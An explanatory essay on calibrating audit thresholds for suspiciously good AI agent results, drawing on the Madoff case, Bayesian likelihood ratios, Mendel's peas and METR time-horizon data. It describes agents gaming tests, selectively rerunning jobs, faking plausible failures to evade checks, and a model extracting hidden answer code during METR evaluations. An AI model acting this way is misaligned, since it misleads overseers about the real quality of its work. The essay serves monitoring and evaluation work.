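# Setting anomaly thresholds when AI agents may be genuinely excellent

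## Why very good results trigger audits, and what goes wrong when they become common

An anomaly threshold is a cut-off on some measured feature of a piece of work, such as a test score, a rate of return or the length of an unbroken run of successes. When a result passes the cut-off, someone checks it before relying on it. Unlike most quality control, which looks for bad work, these thresholds pick out work that looks too good or too even, because honest work usually includes some failures and variation. Organisations sometimes apply them to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent that reports a perfect score may have done the job well, but it may also have found a loophole in the test or made a mistake that accidentally raised the score, or the test itself may have been broken.

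All of this depends on honest excellence being rare. That was a fair assumption for agents a few years ago, but it is becoming a poor one. Finance had the same problem earlier with fund managers, because some of them really are skilled.

### Madoff and the SEC's screen

Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. Sherwood News' *Madoff's marvellous returns* gives the record of Fairfield Sentry, a fund that placed its clients' money with Madoff: 215 months of reported returns from 1990 to 2008, of which 198 were positive, with a worst month of −0.64%. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* compared the fund with 41 others over the years 1989 to 2001 and put it first for return relative to risk. On smoothness alone, though, it came third. A rule that ranked funds purely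 by how even their returns were would have sent examiners to two other funds before Madoff's. (Whether the strategy Madoff described could have earned such returns at all is a different test, and a sharper one.)

People suspected Madoff years before his fraud collapsed in December 2008, but there was no competent check. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, examined his firm more than once. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) concluded that press articles from 2001 had contained enough detail to warrant scrutiny. It also concluded that the examiners never obtained trading data from an independent source, data that would probably have exposed the fictitious trades. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*, the examiners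 took Madoff's word even when he attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market.

Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's director of enforcement, described part of the remedy when asked about Madoff at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 10 March 2011 (*Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's Operations*, 2011). He said the agency was "canvassing all hedge funds for aberrational performance" and would look for anybody who steadily beat the market indexes by 3%. Hedge funds are private investment funds that disclose little about how they trade. A screen that took little staff time was appealing because, according to other testimony that day, the SEC had 859 examiners for more than 20,000 registered firms and had examined only 9% of investment advisers in fiscal year 2010.

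By December the programme had a name, the Aberrational Performance Inquiry, and a looser test. The SEC (2011) announced that it was looking for performance that seemed inconsistent with a fund's strategy or with other benchmarks. Two of the four cases it described were close to what one would expect. ThinkStrategy Capital Management had reported a 22.6% gain for 2007, when one of its funds lost 77.9%, according to court papers reproduced in Harrington's *What's an Honest Hedge Fund Manager to do*. The SEC alleged that a portfolio manager at the Millennium Global Emerging Credit Fund had given the fund's valuation agent invented prices, inflating the value of the fund's holdings by as much as $163 million.

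The other two cases had much less to do with faked returns. The SEC accused the manager of Solaris of secretly putting the fund's money into a struggling company that the manager also chaired. It accused the owners of LeadDog of hiding conflicts of interest and one owner's regulatory history. The heads of the SEC unit said outlier returns had sometimes been "a telltale sign that something else was amiss". So investigators used strange results to decide where to look, but they still had to find out what was wrong.

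The industry's advisers objected quickly. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *SEC Enforcement Division To Focus On Hedge Funds That Outperform The Market* (2011), asked why skilled managers and their investors should bear the cost of an investigation merely for beating the market, and where the 3% figure had come from. Harrington pointed out that hedge funds sell unusual performance, and joked about "Goldilocks alpha", returns high enough to please clients but low enough to avoid an investigation. The concern behind the joke is serious, because a threshold that flags very good results gives honest people a reason to hide some of theirs.

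The SEC later moved away from the single number. *SEC aberrational performance inquiry using data-driven tools to uncover adviser misconduct*, a 2013 Financier Worldwide article by two lawyers, reports that the agency denied using fixed thresholds and tested both for very high returns and for returns that stayed steady while markets did not. The article counts at least seven enforcement actions from a screen that covered thousands of funds. That count includes only the screen's successes. Answering the honest managers' complaint would require knowing how many honest funds the screen also flagged.

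### What a flag is worth: a worked example

Suppose a company receives 10,000 results from AI agents each month. Some are spurious, meaning they look excellent but aren't, because of cheating, error or a faulty measure. The rest are genuine, meaning they are as good as they look, whether that is very good or only average. The base rate is the share of all results, before any are flagged, that are spurious. Here it is 1%, so the company receives 100 spurious results and 9,900 genuine ones each month.

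The company wants to find the 100. It could audit every piece of work, checking each one independently, but an audit takes much more effort than reading the reported result, and the company can't do 10,000 a month. So it sets up a trigger, a rule that sends a piece of work to audit when some measured feature passes a threshold, such as a score above 98% on a test suite.

Two numbers describe how the trigger behaves. Its sensitivity is the share of spurious results that it flags; say 90%, or 90 of the 100. Its false-positive rate is the share of genuine results that it flags; say 5%, or 495 of the 9,900. The auditors therefore receive 585 pieces of work, and 90 of them are spurious. That last proportion, the share of flagged results that are spurious, is the precision, and it comes to about 15%. In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*:

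precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A flagged result is only 15% likely to be spurious, though many people assume the figure is 90% because the trigger catches 90% of spurious results. Genuine results outnumber spurious ones by 99 to 1, so even if the trigger flags only a small share of them, they make up most of the flagged results. The trigger is still useful. Random audits would find one spurious result in every hundred checks, while audits of flagged results find one in every six or seven. The company finds 90% of its spurious results by auditing about 6% of its work.

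Real figures for hedge funds look worse. *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bollen and Pool, 2012) builds statistical flags from reported returns, such as too few losing months or too many repeated figures, and tests them on funds with known violations. *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (Luce, 2010) gives numbers from an earlier version of the work. Of 8,770 funds, 195 had faced SEC enforcement or investor lawsuits, a base rate of about 2%. Returns that looked random triggered one flag for 51% of the funds with reporting violations and 23% of the funds with no known problem.

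The difference between those percentages is useful, but 23% of the 8,575 funds with no known problem is about 1,970 funds, while 51% of the problem funds is at most 99, even if all 195 had a reporting violation. So on the known cases, no more than about one flag in twenty was right. Combining the flags helps. Bilney (2013), in a digest of the published study, reports that almost half the funds with reporting violations had a higher combined risk score than 90% of unblemished funds. With the same fund counts, roughly one flag in ten would be correct, at best.

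However, Bollen suggests in Vanderbilt University's *How to Catch a Hedge Fund Cheater* (2011) that some of the flagged funds with "no known problem" may be frauds that nobody has charged yet. If so, the true precision is higher than the calculation gives, but nobody can tell from the data how much higher. Counting unaudited agent work as genuine creates the same problem.

### The same trigger after agents improve

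Suppose the agents get better at the job and the company keeps its threshold at 98%. Spurious results are as common as before, and the trigger still flags 90 of them, but more of the genuine work now scores above 98%. The table shows the results as that share rises from 5% to 40%.

| Genuine work above the threshold | Genuine results flagged | Spurious results flagged | Precision | Audits per spurious result found |
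|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 90 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 8% | 12 |
| 20% | 1,980 | 90 | 4% | 23 |
| 40% | 3,960 | 90 | 2% | 45 |

The trigger and the amount of cheating are the same in every row, but by the bottom row the auditors face 4,050 flags a month, and 2% of them identify actual cheating.

The company can mistake its agents' improvement for a decline in their honesty in two ways. A manager who sees the number of flags rise almost sevenfold may well conclude that cheating has risen sharply. Someone who assumes, from the old precision, that each flagged result has a 15% chance of being fake will overestimate that chance about sevenfold.

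The practical damage comes from the limit on audits. Suppose the company has staff for 585 audits a month, which used to cover every flag. With 4,050 flags in the queue and no way of ranking them, those 585 audits will find about 13 spurious results where they once found 90. Picking 585 pieces of work at random from the whole 10,000 would find about six. The trigger is still better than chance, by a factor of a little over two, but most of what the company built it for is gone. (Auditors who find nothing wrong in 44 checks out of 45 will probably also start to check less carefully, which the arithmetic leaves out.)

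The 40% figure is invented, but measurements from late 2026 show that agents' honest work is getting much better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete, measured by the time a human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates those estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that would take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

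The improvement is uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment, and that when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Excellent results are now fairly ordinary on coding tasks with automatic tests but still surprising on open-ended design tasks, so a company that uses one threshold for both will set it wrong for at least one.

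So the company has to set a baseline, which is the distribution of results (both average and spread) that it expects honest work to produce on a given kind of task. The 5% in the example was true of an old baseline, and it went out of date even though nobody changed the trigger. For new kinds of work, there may be no record from which to build a baseline.

Once the company has a baseline, it must set a threshold. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue of 4,050 flags, but it would also let more spurious results through. How many depends on how high they score. An agent that has found a loophole in a test can often score 100%, and no threshold can be higher than that. If much of the genuine work also scores 100%, the score can no longer separate the two, and the company needs to measure something else. Even where the score still separates them, the right threshold depends on the cost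 of an audit and the harm done by missing a spurious result. The example doesn't yet include either.

The company also has to decide how to update the baseline as agents improve. If it never updates it, it ends up in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table. If it updates the baseline from whatever results come in, spurious results that got past the trigger enter along with genuine ones, and the next fake of the same kind looks normal.

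## How much a perfect or unusually even record proves

Suppose an agent reports ten successes in ten tasks. Whether that is suspicious depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a record if the work is spurious divided by its probability if the work is genuine. If the ratio is 1, the record is no evidence either way. A ratio of 100 is strong evidence that the work is spurious, though whether it is strong enough to act on depends on how common spurious work is overall.

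### From prior odds to posterior odds

Write S for "the work is spurious", G for "the work is genuine" and E for what the company has observed. P(S | E) is then the probability that the work is spurious, given the observation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, gives

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E)

P(G | E) = P(E | G) × P(G) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(E) and leaves

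P(S | E) / P(G | E) = [P(S) / P(G)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | G)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds here are the probability that the work is spurious divided by the probability that it is genuine, so a 1% base rate of spurious work means prior odds of 1 to 99. The probability that the work is spurious equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The company's 98% trigger flagged 90% of spurious results and 5% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/99 by 18 gives odds of 0.18, or a probability of 15%, the same precision as before. When 40% of genuine work passes the threshold, the ratio drops to 2.25. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the false-positive rate, even if the trigger catches every fake.

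### Ten successes in ten tasks

If a faker always shows success, and an honest agent succeeds at each task independently with probability *p*, then the faker produces a perfect record on ten tasks with probability 1 and the honest agent with probability *p*^10. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/*p*^10. The table starts from a 1% base rate of faking.

| Honest success rate | Honest agents with ten out of ten | Likelihood ratio | Probability the record is spurious | Straight successes needed for a ratio of 100 |
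|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 | 91% | 7 |
| 80% | 11% | 9.3 | 8.6% | 21 |
| 90% | 35% | 2.9 | 2.8% | 44 |
| 95% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 90 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1% | 459 |

A perfect record is strong evidence of cheating if an honest agent would succeed on only 50% of tasks. The same record raises the probability of cheating only from 1% to 1.1% if an honest agent would succeed on 99%. At that success rate, it takes about 460 straight successes to reach a likelihood ratio of 100, and even that only raises a 1% base rate to roughly even odds.

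A perfect record on real tasks proves even less, because the results are correlated. An agent that can do one task of a certain kind can usually do the next. Suppose honest agents succeed half the time on average, but half of them succeed at 90% of tasks and the other half at 10%. About 17% of honest agents will then get ten out of ten, so the ratio falls from 1,024 to 5.7.

When honest agents have a very high average success rate, no perfect record is long enough to prove much. Suppose they succeed 99% of the time on average, because nine in ten never fail at this kind of work and the rest succeed at 90% of it. At least nine in ten honest agents would then have a perfect record, however long the run, so the likelihood ratio can't rise above 1.11.

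Assuming that fakers always succeed can also make a perfect record look more suspicious than it is. A faker who lets 5% of tasks fail to seem plausible is less likely to show ten out of ten than an honest agent with a 99% success rate. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.66, so the perfect record is weak evidence of honesty.

### Records that vary too little

People who invent results often make them too regular. AIJ Investment Advisors, a Japanese firm, claimed to have earned its investors 241% since 2002. Vanderbilt University's *Do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012) notes that an industry newsletter called its returns "unnaturally stable" in 2009, well before the scandal broke.

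There is a simple test for this. Take *n* results, compute their variance *s*² (the square of their standard deviation), and compare it with the variance σ² that honest work should have. The statistic is

(*n* − 1)*s*² / σ²

If the results are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom and an average of *n* − 1. Quality inspectors usually worry about values that are too high, while someone looking for faked results checks the lower tail for values too close to zero.

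For example, suppose an agent works through 20 batches of 100 tasks each, and its success rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If honest agents succeed at each task with probability *p*, the standard deviation of their success rate over 100 tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), which is 5 points at *p* = 0.5. The chi-square statistic is then 19 × 2.5²/5² = 4.75. For honest work it averages 19 and is that low about 4 times in 10,000.

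But honest agents' scores vary less as the agents improve. At *p* = 0.93 the expected standard deviation is 2.55 points, so the same 20 batches vary as much as they should. At *p* = 0.99 it is 1 point, and nearly three quarters of honest batches score 99 or 100, so scores can hardly be more even than expected. An auditor who still expects a standard deviation of 5 points will flag good agents whose scores vary by a normal amount.

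The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard. If the company reuses the same 100 tasks, and an agent always solves the same 50 and fails the rest, it will score 50 every time. The test would flag that record as impossible even though the agent didn't cheat.

### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel's experiments with garden peas, which became the foundation of genetics, are the most famous case of data criticized for fitting a theory too well. Mendel held that the offspring of hybrid plants show the dominant and recessive forms of a trait in a ratio of 3 to 1. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, where the theory predicts 5,493 and 1,831.

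A miss of 19 seeds in 7,324 is unremarkable in one experiment, but it is odd that nearly all of Mendel's experiments came out about that close. The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon noticed this in 1901 and wrote to a colleague that Mendel was "either a black liar, or a wonderful man" (Radick, 2022, *Mendel the fraud?*).

Ronald Fisher published the full analysis in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), using a test related to the variance test. For each experiment, he squared the gap between each count and its prediction, divided by the prediction, and added up the results. Honest counts contribute about 1 for each degree of freedom, or independent comparison. Mendel's experiments have 84 degrees of freedom, but their total is only 41.6.

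Fisher put the chance of Mendel's data fitting expectations so closely at about 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got 2 in 100,000. Fisher suspected invention because most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations, so the numbers they make up stay too close to the expected ones. He concluded that someone had falsified most of the data, but he suspected an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" rather than Mendel.

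Few people took notice until the centenary of Mendel's work in the 1960s. Pires and Branco count at least fifty papers after that. They suppose that Mendel repeated the experiments that fitted worst and reported the better run, which would explain his results without invented numbers.

To see how that works, give each experiment a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least as bad. For honest, fully reported experiments, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If Mendel repeated every experiment whose p-value fell below some level α, then a reported p-value below *x* (for *x* up to α) requires both runs to fall below *x*. The chance of that is *x*² instead of *x*, so poor fits nearly vanish from the record. Pires and Branco found that α = 0.2 matches the data best, which means repeating about one experiment in five. Under that rule, a total fit as close as Mendel's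 would turn up about a third of the time. (Mendel did describe repeating one poorly fitting experiment, but he published both runs.)

In *Mendel's pea crosses*, Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019) go further and argue that there is nothing to explain. An earlier analysis had split the data into 84 ratios whose chi-square values summed to 48.9, against an expected 84. Ellis and colleagues added four extreme single-plant counts that Mendel had also published, such as 43 round seeds to 2 wrinkled, and got totals between 86 and 91, against an expected 88.

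This is less convincing than it looks. Those four counts contribute about 41 to the total, which is nearly the whole difference, and Mendel had chosen them because they were extreme. Ellis and colleagues concede that including them is open to objection, and also try a grouping that leaves them out. Their better argument is that Mendel may have scored two of the traits on the same plants. If so, the experiments were not independent and Fisher should not have added their results together.

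Everyone agrees that Mendel's laws were right, but pea geneticists still disagree about why his data fit them so closely. *Mendel* (Sussmilch, Ross and Reid, 2022) contrasts the views of Ellis and colleagues with those of the geneticist Norman Weeden, who checked other breeders' counts and found that peas do not naturally produce ratios as neat as Mendel's. Weeden thought Mendel had not left out enough data to explain the close fit. His preferred explanation was biased sorting of doubtful seeds, though he did not rule out falsification by an assistant. Radick describes the consensus as roughly what it was when the debate began, which is that the data are improbably good but that this alone is not evidence of fraud.

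Fisher's tiny probability is only the denominator of a likelihood ratio. It is the chance of getting such data from work that was honest, independent and reported in full, and the data could be improbable because any one of those assumptions is false. Selective repeats, biased sorting and a helpful assistant would all produce too close a fit, so an auditor can't tell from the fit alone which of them happened. An agent that reruns a job until the numbers look right and submits only the best run would produce the same pattern without inventing any data.

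### Too many successes in the journals

Scientific journals also contain perfect records, in which every reported study of a theory succeeds. A study's power is the probability that it finds a statistically significant result when the effect it looks for is real. Even if a theory is true, some studies of it should therefore fail, unless every study has very high power.

Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, developed a test that compares how many studies in a set succeeded with how many should have, given their power. Ten studies with 50% power should give about five successes. An excess can come from unpublished failures, selective analysis or fabrication, and the test does not distinguish between them. Ioannidis and Trikalinos found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of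 earlier ones), but warned that the test depends on prior assumptions and should be used cautiously.

The psychologist Greg Francis was less cautious and used it on individual papers. He argues in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* (2013) that a string of successful replications can be too good to be true, and cites Daryl Bem's experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events.

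Uri Simonsohn (2012), in *It Does Not Follow*, replied that Francis's critiques were themselves cherry-picked. This is a good objection. If an analyst tests a hundred honest papers with a rule that honest papers fail 10% of the time, about ten will fail. If the analyst then publishes only those ten, each looks like a discovery. The reader needs to know how many papers the analyst tested, just as a company needs to know how many results its trigger has screened.

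One answer is to pick the targets at random. In a mailing-list discussion, *The Greg Francis critiques* (2012), Jelte Wicherts reported that he and Marjan Bakker had applied this test and another to a random sample of psychological meta-analyses from 2011 and found problems in about half. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers pointed out in the same discussion that Simonsohn's objection assumes plenty of papers pass. Francis later surveyed multi-study articles in the journal *Psychological Science*. Replication Index, a blog on research methods, defends that survey and argues that the questionable practices it pointed to plausibly explain why so many psychology findings later failed to replicate.

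The cherry-picking charge does not invalidate the test, but two other complaints limit it. *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* (Etz, 2014) points out that finding some bias does not show that the bias matters, since a paper with one missing failure may still be right. According to a later post on Replication Index, Simonsohn also argued that nobody needs a statistical test to reveal publication bias. If nearly every set of papers is missing some failures, showing that one more is too adds little.

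The test's other weakness matters more for monitoring AI agents. Replication Index explains that the test falsely suggests bias when the analyst underestimates average power, which corresponds here to an agent's honest success rate. An analyst who assumes 50% when the truth is 90% will treat a one-in-three event as a one-in-a-thousand event. In *It really just does not follow, comments on Francis (2013)* (2013), Simonsohn concluded that people who build such tools should anticipate misuse and design safeguards.

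### A likelihood ratio measured on hedge funds

The figures so far come from assumptions about what fakers do. Bollen and Pool could measure it, because regulators and investors had already identified some of the problem funds. Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010) lists the patterns they looked for:

- a break in the distribution of returns at zero, as though managers had nudged small losses into small gains;
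- little correlation with the returns that known trading strategies produce;
- smooth returns in which each month resembles the one before, which is what a manager gets by reporting a moving average;
- losses that appear gradually while gains appear at once;
- signs of made-up numbers, such as too many zeros, too many repeated figures or too few losses.

The researchers set the trigger points with statistical formulas and simulations, using returns from 1994 to 2008. In Bilney's example, the test for too few losses flags a fund when the probability of so few is below 10%. The test is therefore designed to flag up to about one honest fund in ten, so its likelihood ratio can't be much above 10 even if it catches every fraud.

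The measured ratios are lower. Luce reports that the flag on random-looking returns was raised for 51% of charged funds and 23% of uncharged ones, a ratio of 2.2. That is about as informative as a run of eight successes from an agent that honestly succeeds 90% of the time. The combined risk score has a higher ratio, about 5 (almost 50% against 10%).

Multiplying the ratios of several flags to get a bigger number is valid only if the flags are independent among frauds and also among honest funds. These flags overlap, since smoothing a fund's returns also removes some of its losses. Bollen and Pool avoided this problem by scoring all the flags together and then measuring how often each group passed a given score.

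Even the measured ratios could be too high or too low. If some of the uncharged funds are undetected frauds, the true ratio is higher. But if strange returns helped get some of the charged funds caught, charged funds look stranger than frauds in general, and the true ratio is lower. A company that measures its trigger only on cheating it has already caught will have the same problem.

A fund whose returns don't match any known strategy may be fabricating them, or it may be skilled enough to deliver the unusual returns it promised.

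### Features that stay rare in honest work

The ratio is at most 1 divided by the chance of seeing the feature in honest work, so a feature remains strong evidence only while it is rare in honest work. An agent with a 99% average success rate can still be very unlikely to succeed at some tasks. If honest agents succeed at one of those tasks 2% of the time, a reported success on it has a ratio of up to 50, regardless of how often they succeed at other tasks. The extreme case is a task that nobody can complete honestly.

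Fisher's second argument against Mendel's data was of this kind. To find out which plants carried a hidden recessive trait, Mendel grew ten offspring from each and checked them for the trait. About 5.6% of carriers (0.75^10) would show it in none of the ten, and Mendel would have counted them as non-carriers. He expected 200 non-carriers in 600 plants, but that figure ignored this error. An honest count should have come to about 222, and he reported 201. Fisher put the chance of a deviation this favorable to Mendel's expectation at 1 in 29, and at 1 in 444 for a similar result in a later experiment.

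The argument is clever, and in principle much better than pointing at a close fit, but it depends on knowing how Mendel did the work. Ellis and colleagues reply that he is unlikely to have grown exactly ten offspring from every plant. He never gave the number for the later experiment, and he could have identified the trait in seedlings by the colour at the base of their leaves, which would have let him check many more than ten. With enough offspring, the error disappears and his target would have been right. Similarly, an agent's success counts as evidence of cheating only if the company is right about what honest work could achieve, and an honest success rate that was 2% last year may be 60% this year.

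Failures can also be evidence of faking if they fall on tasks that honest agents rarely fail. Suppose honest agents succeed 99.9% of the time on 90 easy tasks and 91% of the time on 10 hard ones, for an average of 99%. When an honest agent fails exactly once, the failure falls on an easy task about 8% of the time, compared with 90% for a faker who adds one failure at random to look natural. A single failure on an easy task therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 11 in favor of faking, while a perfect score on all 100 tasks has a ratio of about 3. If there are two failures, both on easy tasks, the ratio is over 100.

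A faker who knows which tasks are hard can put the failures there and escape this check. The company also has to know which tasks are hard *for agents*, which may not be the ones that people find hard. Otherwise, an honest agent that fails a task people find easy would look like a careless faker.

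## Predicting the spread of honest results on work with no track record

Every likelihood ratio so far has depended on how often honest agents succeed. Nobody has measured that for a new kind of work, so the company has to predict it. The prediction has to cover the spread of results as well as the average, because a threshold for unusually good results sits far above the average and the company needs to know how often honest work gets that high. The prediction takes six steps. Most of the evidence comes from METR's comparisons of agents with human experts on software tasks.

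### 1. Separate the sources of variation

Scores vary because some tasks are harder than others, because an agent does better on one run than on the next, and because graders mark the same output differently. Repeated measurements can separate the three.

Suppose scores out of 100 have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points). The company has two graders mark the same outputs independently, and the squared difference between their marks averages 18. Each mark contributes half of that, so the grader variance is 9. The company then runs the agent twice on the same tasks, and the squared difference between the two runs' scores averages 50. Half of that is 25, which includes the grader variance of 9, so run-to-run differences account for 16. The remaining 75 of the total variance comes from differences between tasks.

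An average over 25 new tasks then has a variance of 100/25 = 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company reuses 25 tasks whose difficulty it already knows, only the run and grader variance remains, and the standard deviation falls to 1 point. (A grader who marks everything too generously is a different problem, because averaging never removes an error that all the scores share.)

The variance in pass-or-fail results can be split in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent built on GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on each mixed task, differences between tasks account for two thirds of the variance in a single result,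 and run-to-run luck accounts for the rest.

Suppose this agent reports ten successes out of ten. If the successes came from ten different tasks picked at random, the chance of an honest perfect record is 1 in 1,024. If they came from ten runs of one task, the chance is about one in three, because a third of the tasks succeed every time. The company therefore needs to record which task each result came from.

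### 2. Predict success from difficulty

Even if agents have never tried a kind of task, the company may have some idea of how hard it is. METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled human needs. For most of its tasks, it pays experts to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent several times on every task and fits a curve of success against human time. METR (2026) gives the curve in a form equivalent to

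*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task in human time. The time horizon, *h*, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, the odds of success are simply *h* to *t*, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 on a 4-hour task, or 80%.

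Suppose an agent attempts ten 1-hour tasks, ten 4-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks. The table shows the honest results to expect at three horizons, assuming a slope of 1 and independent results.

| Time horizon | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | Expected successes out of 30 | Standard deviation | Chance of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 94% | 80% | 50% | 22.4 | 2.2 | 1 in 17,000 |
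| 40 hours | 98% | 91% | 71% | 26.0 | 1.8 | 1 in 96 |
| 160 hours | 99% | 98% | 91% | 28.8 | 1.1 | 28% |

The expected number is the sum of the 30 probabilities, and the variance is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*). The chance of a perfect record is the product of the probabilities.

The middle row roughly matches the best agents in November 2026, when the update by Kinniment and colleagues put their horizon at about one human working week. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, an agent's horizon grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings, or about a year. Over that year, an honest agent's chance of a perfect record on these 30 tasks rises from almost zero to more than a quarter.

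The slope matters as much as the horizon. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. A slope of 1 would put the 80% horizon at 3 hours; the measured gap implies a slope of about 0.6. With a 160-hour horizon, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.6 reduces the chance of all 30 successes from 28% to 2.4%. An auditor who knows only the 50% horizon could therefore misjudge the probability of a perfect record by a factor of twelve.

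Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, so the company has to average the chance of success over all of them instead of calculating it for a typical one. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success (odds of 9 to 1) on a task of typical difficulty, but half the real tasks are easier, with odds ten times better, and half are harder, with odds ten times worse. The agent then succeeds on 99% of the easier half and 47% of the harder half, for an average of 73%. If the company used the typical figure, it would put the chance of ten straight successes at 35%, but the chance for ten tasks picked at random is 4%.

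Researchers dispute how much this matters for METR's numbers. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, first argued that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and are about ten times too long. METR researchers replied in the comments that their curve already reflects the spread because they fit it to every task of a given length, easy or hard. The post's author accepted that METR does not compute the typical figure but doubted that it computes the average one either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that the reanalysis had treated errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty. A company with its own results can avoid the argument by measuring how often agents succeed on random tasks of each length.

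The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose with human time overall but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. If a company's tasks all fall in that range, sorting them by human time won't help much to predict which ones an agent will fail.

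### How fragile the curve is

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained an expected answer. METR got three very different horizons, depending on how it counted the cheating. The last column shows the result of applying each horizon to the 30 tasks above, again with a slope of 1.

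| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | Chance of an honest 30 out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 1 in 330,000 |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 7% |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | at least 47% |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The standard treatment counts cheating as failure and gives a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR left the cheating out, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

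Each treatment can also distort the baseline for honest work. Counting cheating as success builds it into the baseline, so later cheating looks normal. Counting it as failure sets the baseline too low if the agent could have done some of those tasks honestly. Leaving it out is fine if the agent cheats at random, but if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, the remaining tasks are the easier ones and the baseline is too high. So the company has to detect cheating before it can build the baseline it would use to detect cheating.

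Even without cheating, some parts of the curve are based on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post about METR's 2025 measurements, points out that the leading models' horizons were then between 1 and 4 hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. With 14 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 13 percentage points, and one more success raises the measured rate by 7 points. The post adds that most of the tasks came from cybersecurity and machine learning, so a company could raise its model's score by training on those two subjects.

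A METR researcher replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the shape of the fitted curve, since a quite different curve also produces it. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the success rate on 3-hour tasks. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people misread time horizons.

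METR later enlarged the suite, but the newest models soon reached the limit of what it could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Opus 4.6 and notes that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When it dropped the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, and almost all of that drop came from removing a handful of machine-learning tasks.

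METR also replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only raise its scores. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole fitted curve, and removing them made it steeper. A few odd failures on short tasks can therefore mislead a company that uses such a curve to estimate the honest success rate on long ones.

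The November 2026 update added much longer tasks, which eases the shortage of long tasks. However, Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, and METR's analysis of the older suite found that 80% of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the true time. If a task labelled 16 hours really takes 4, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

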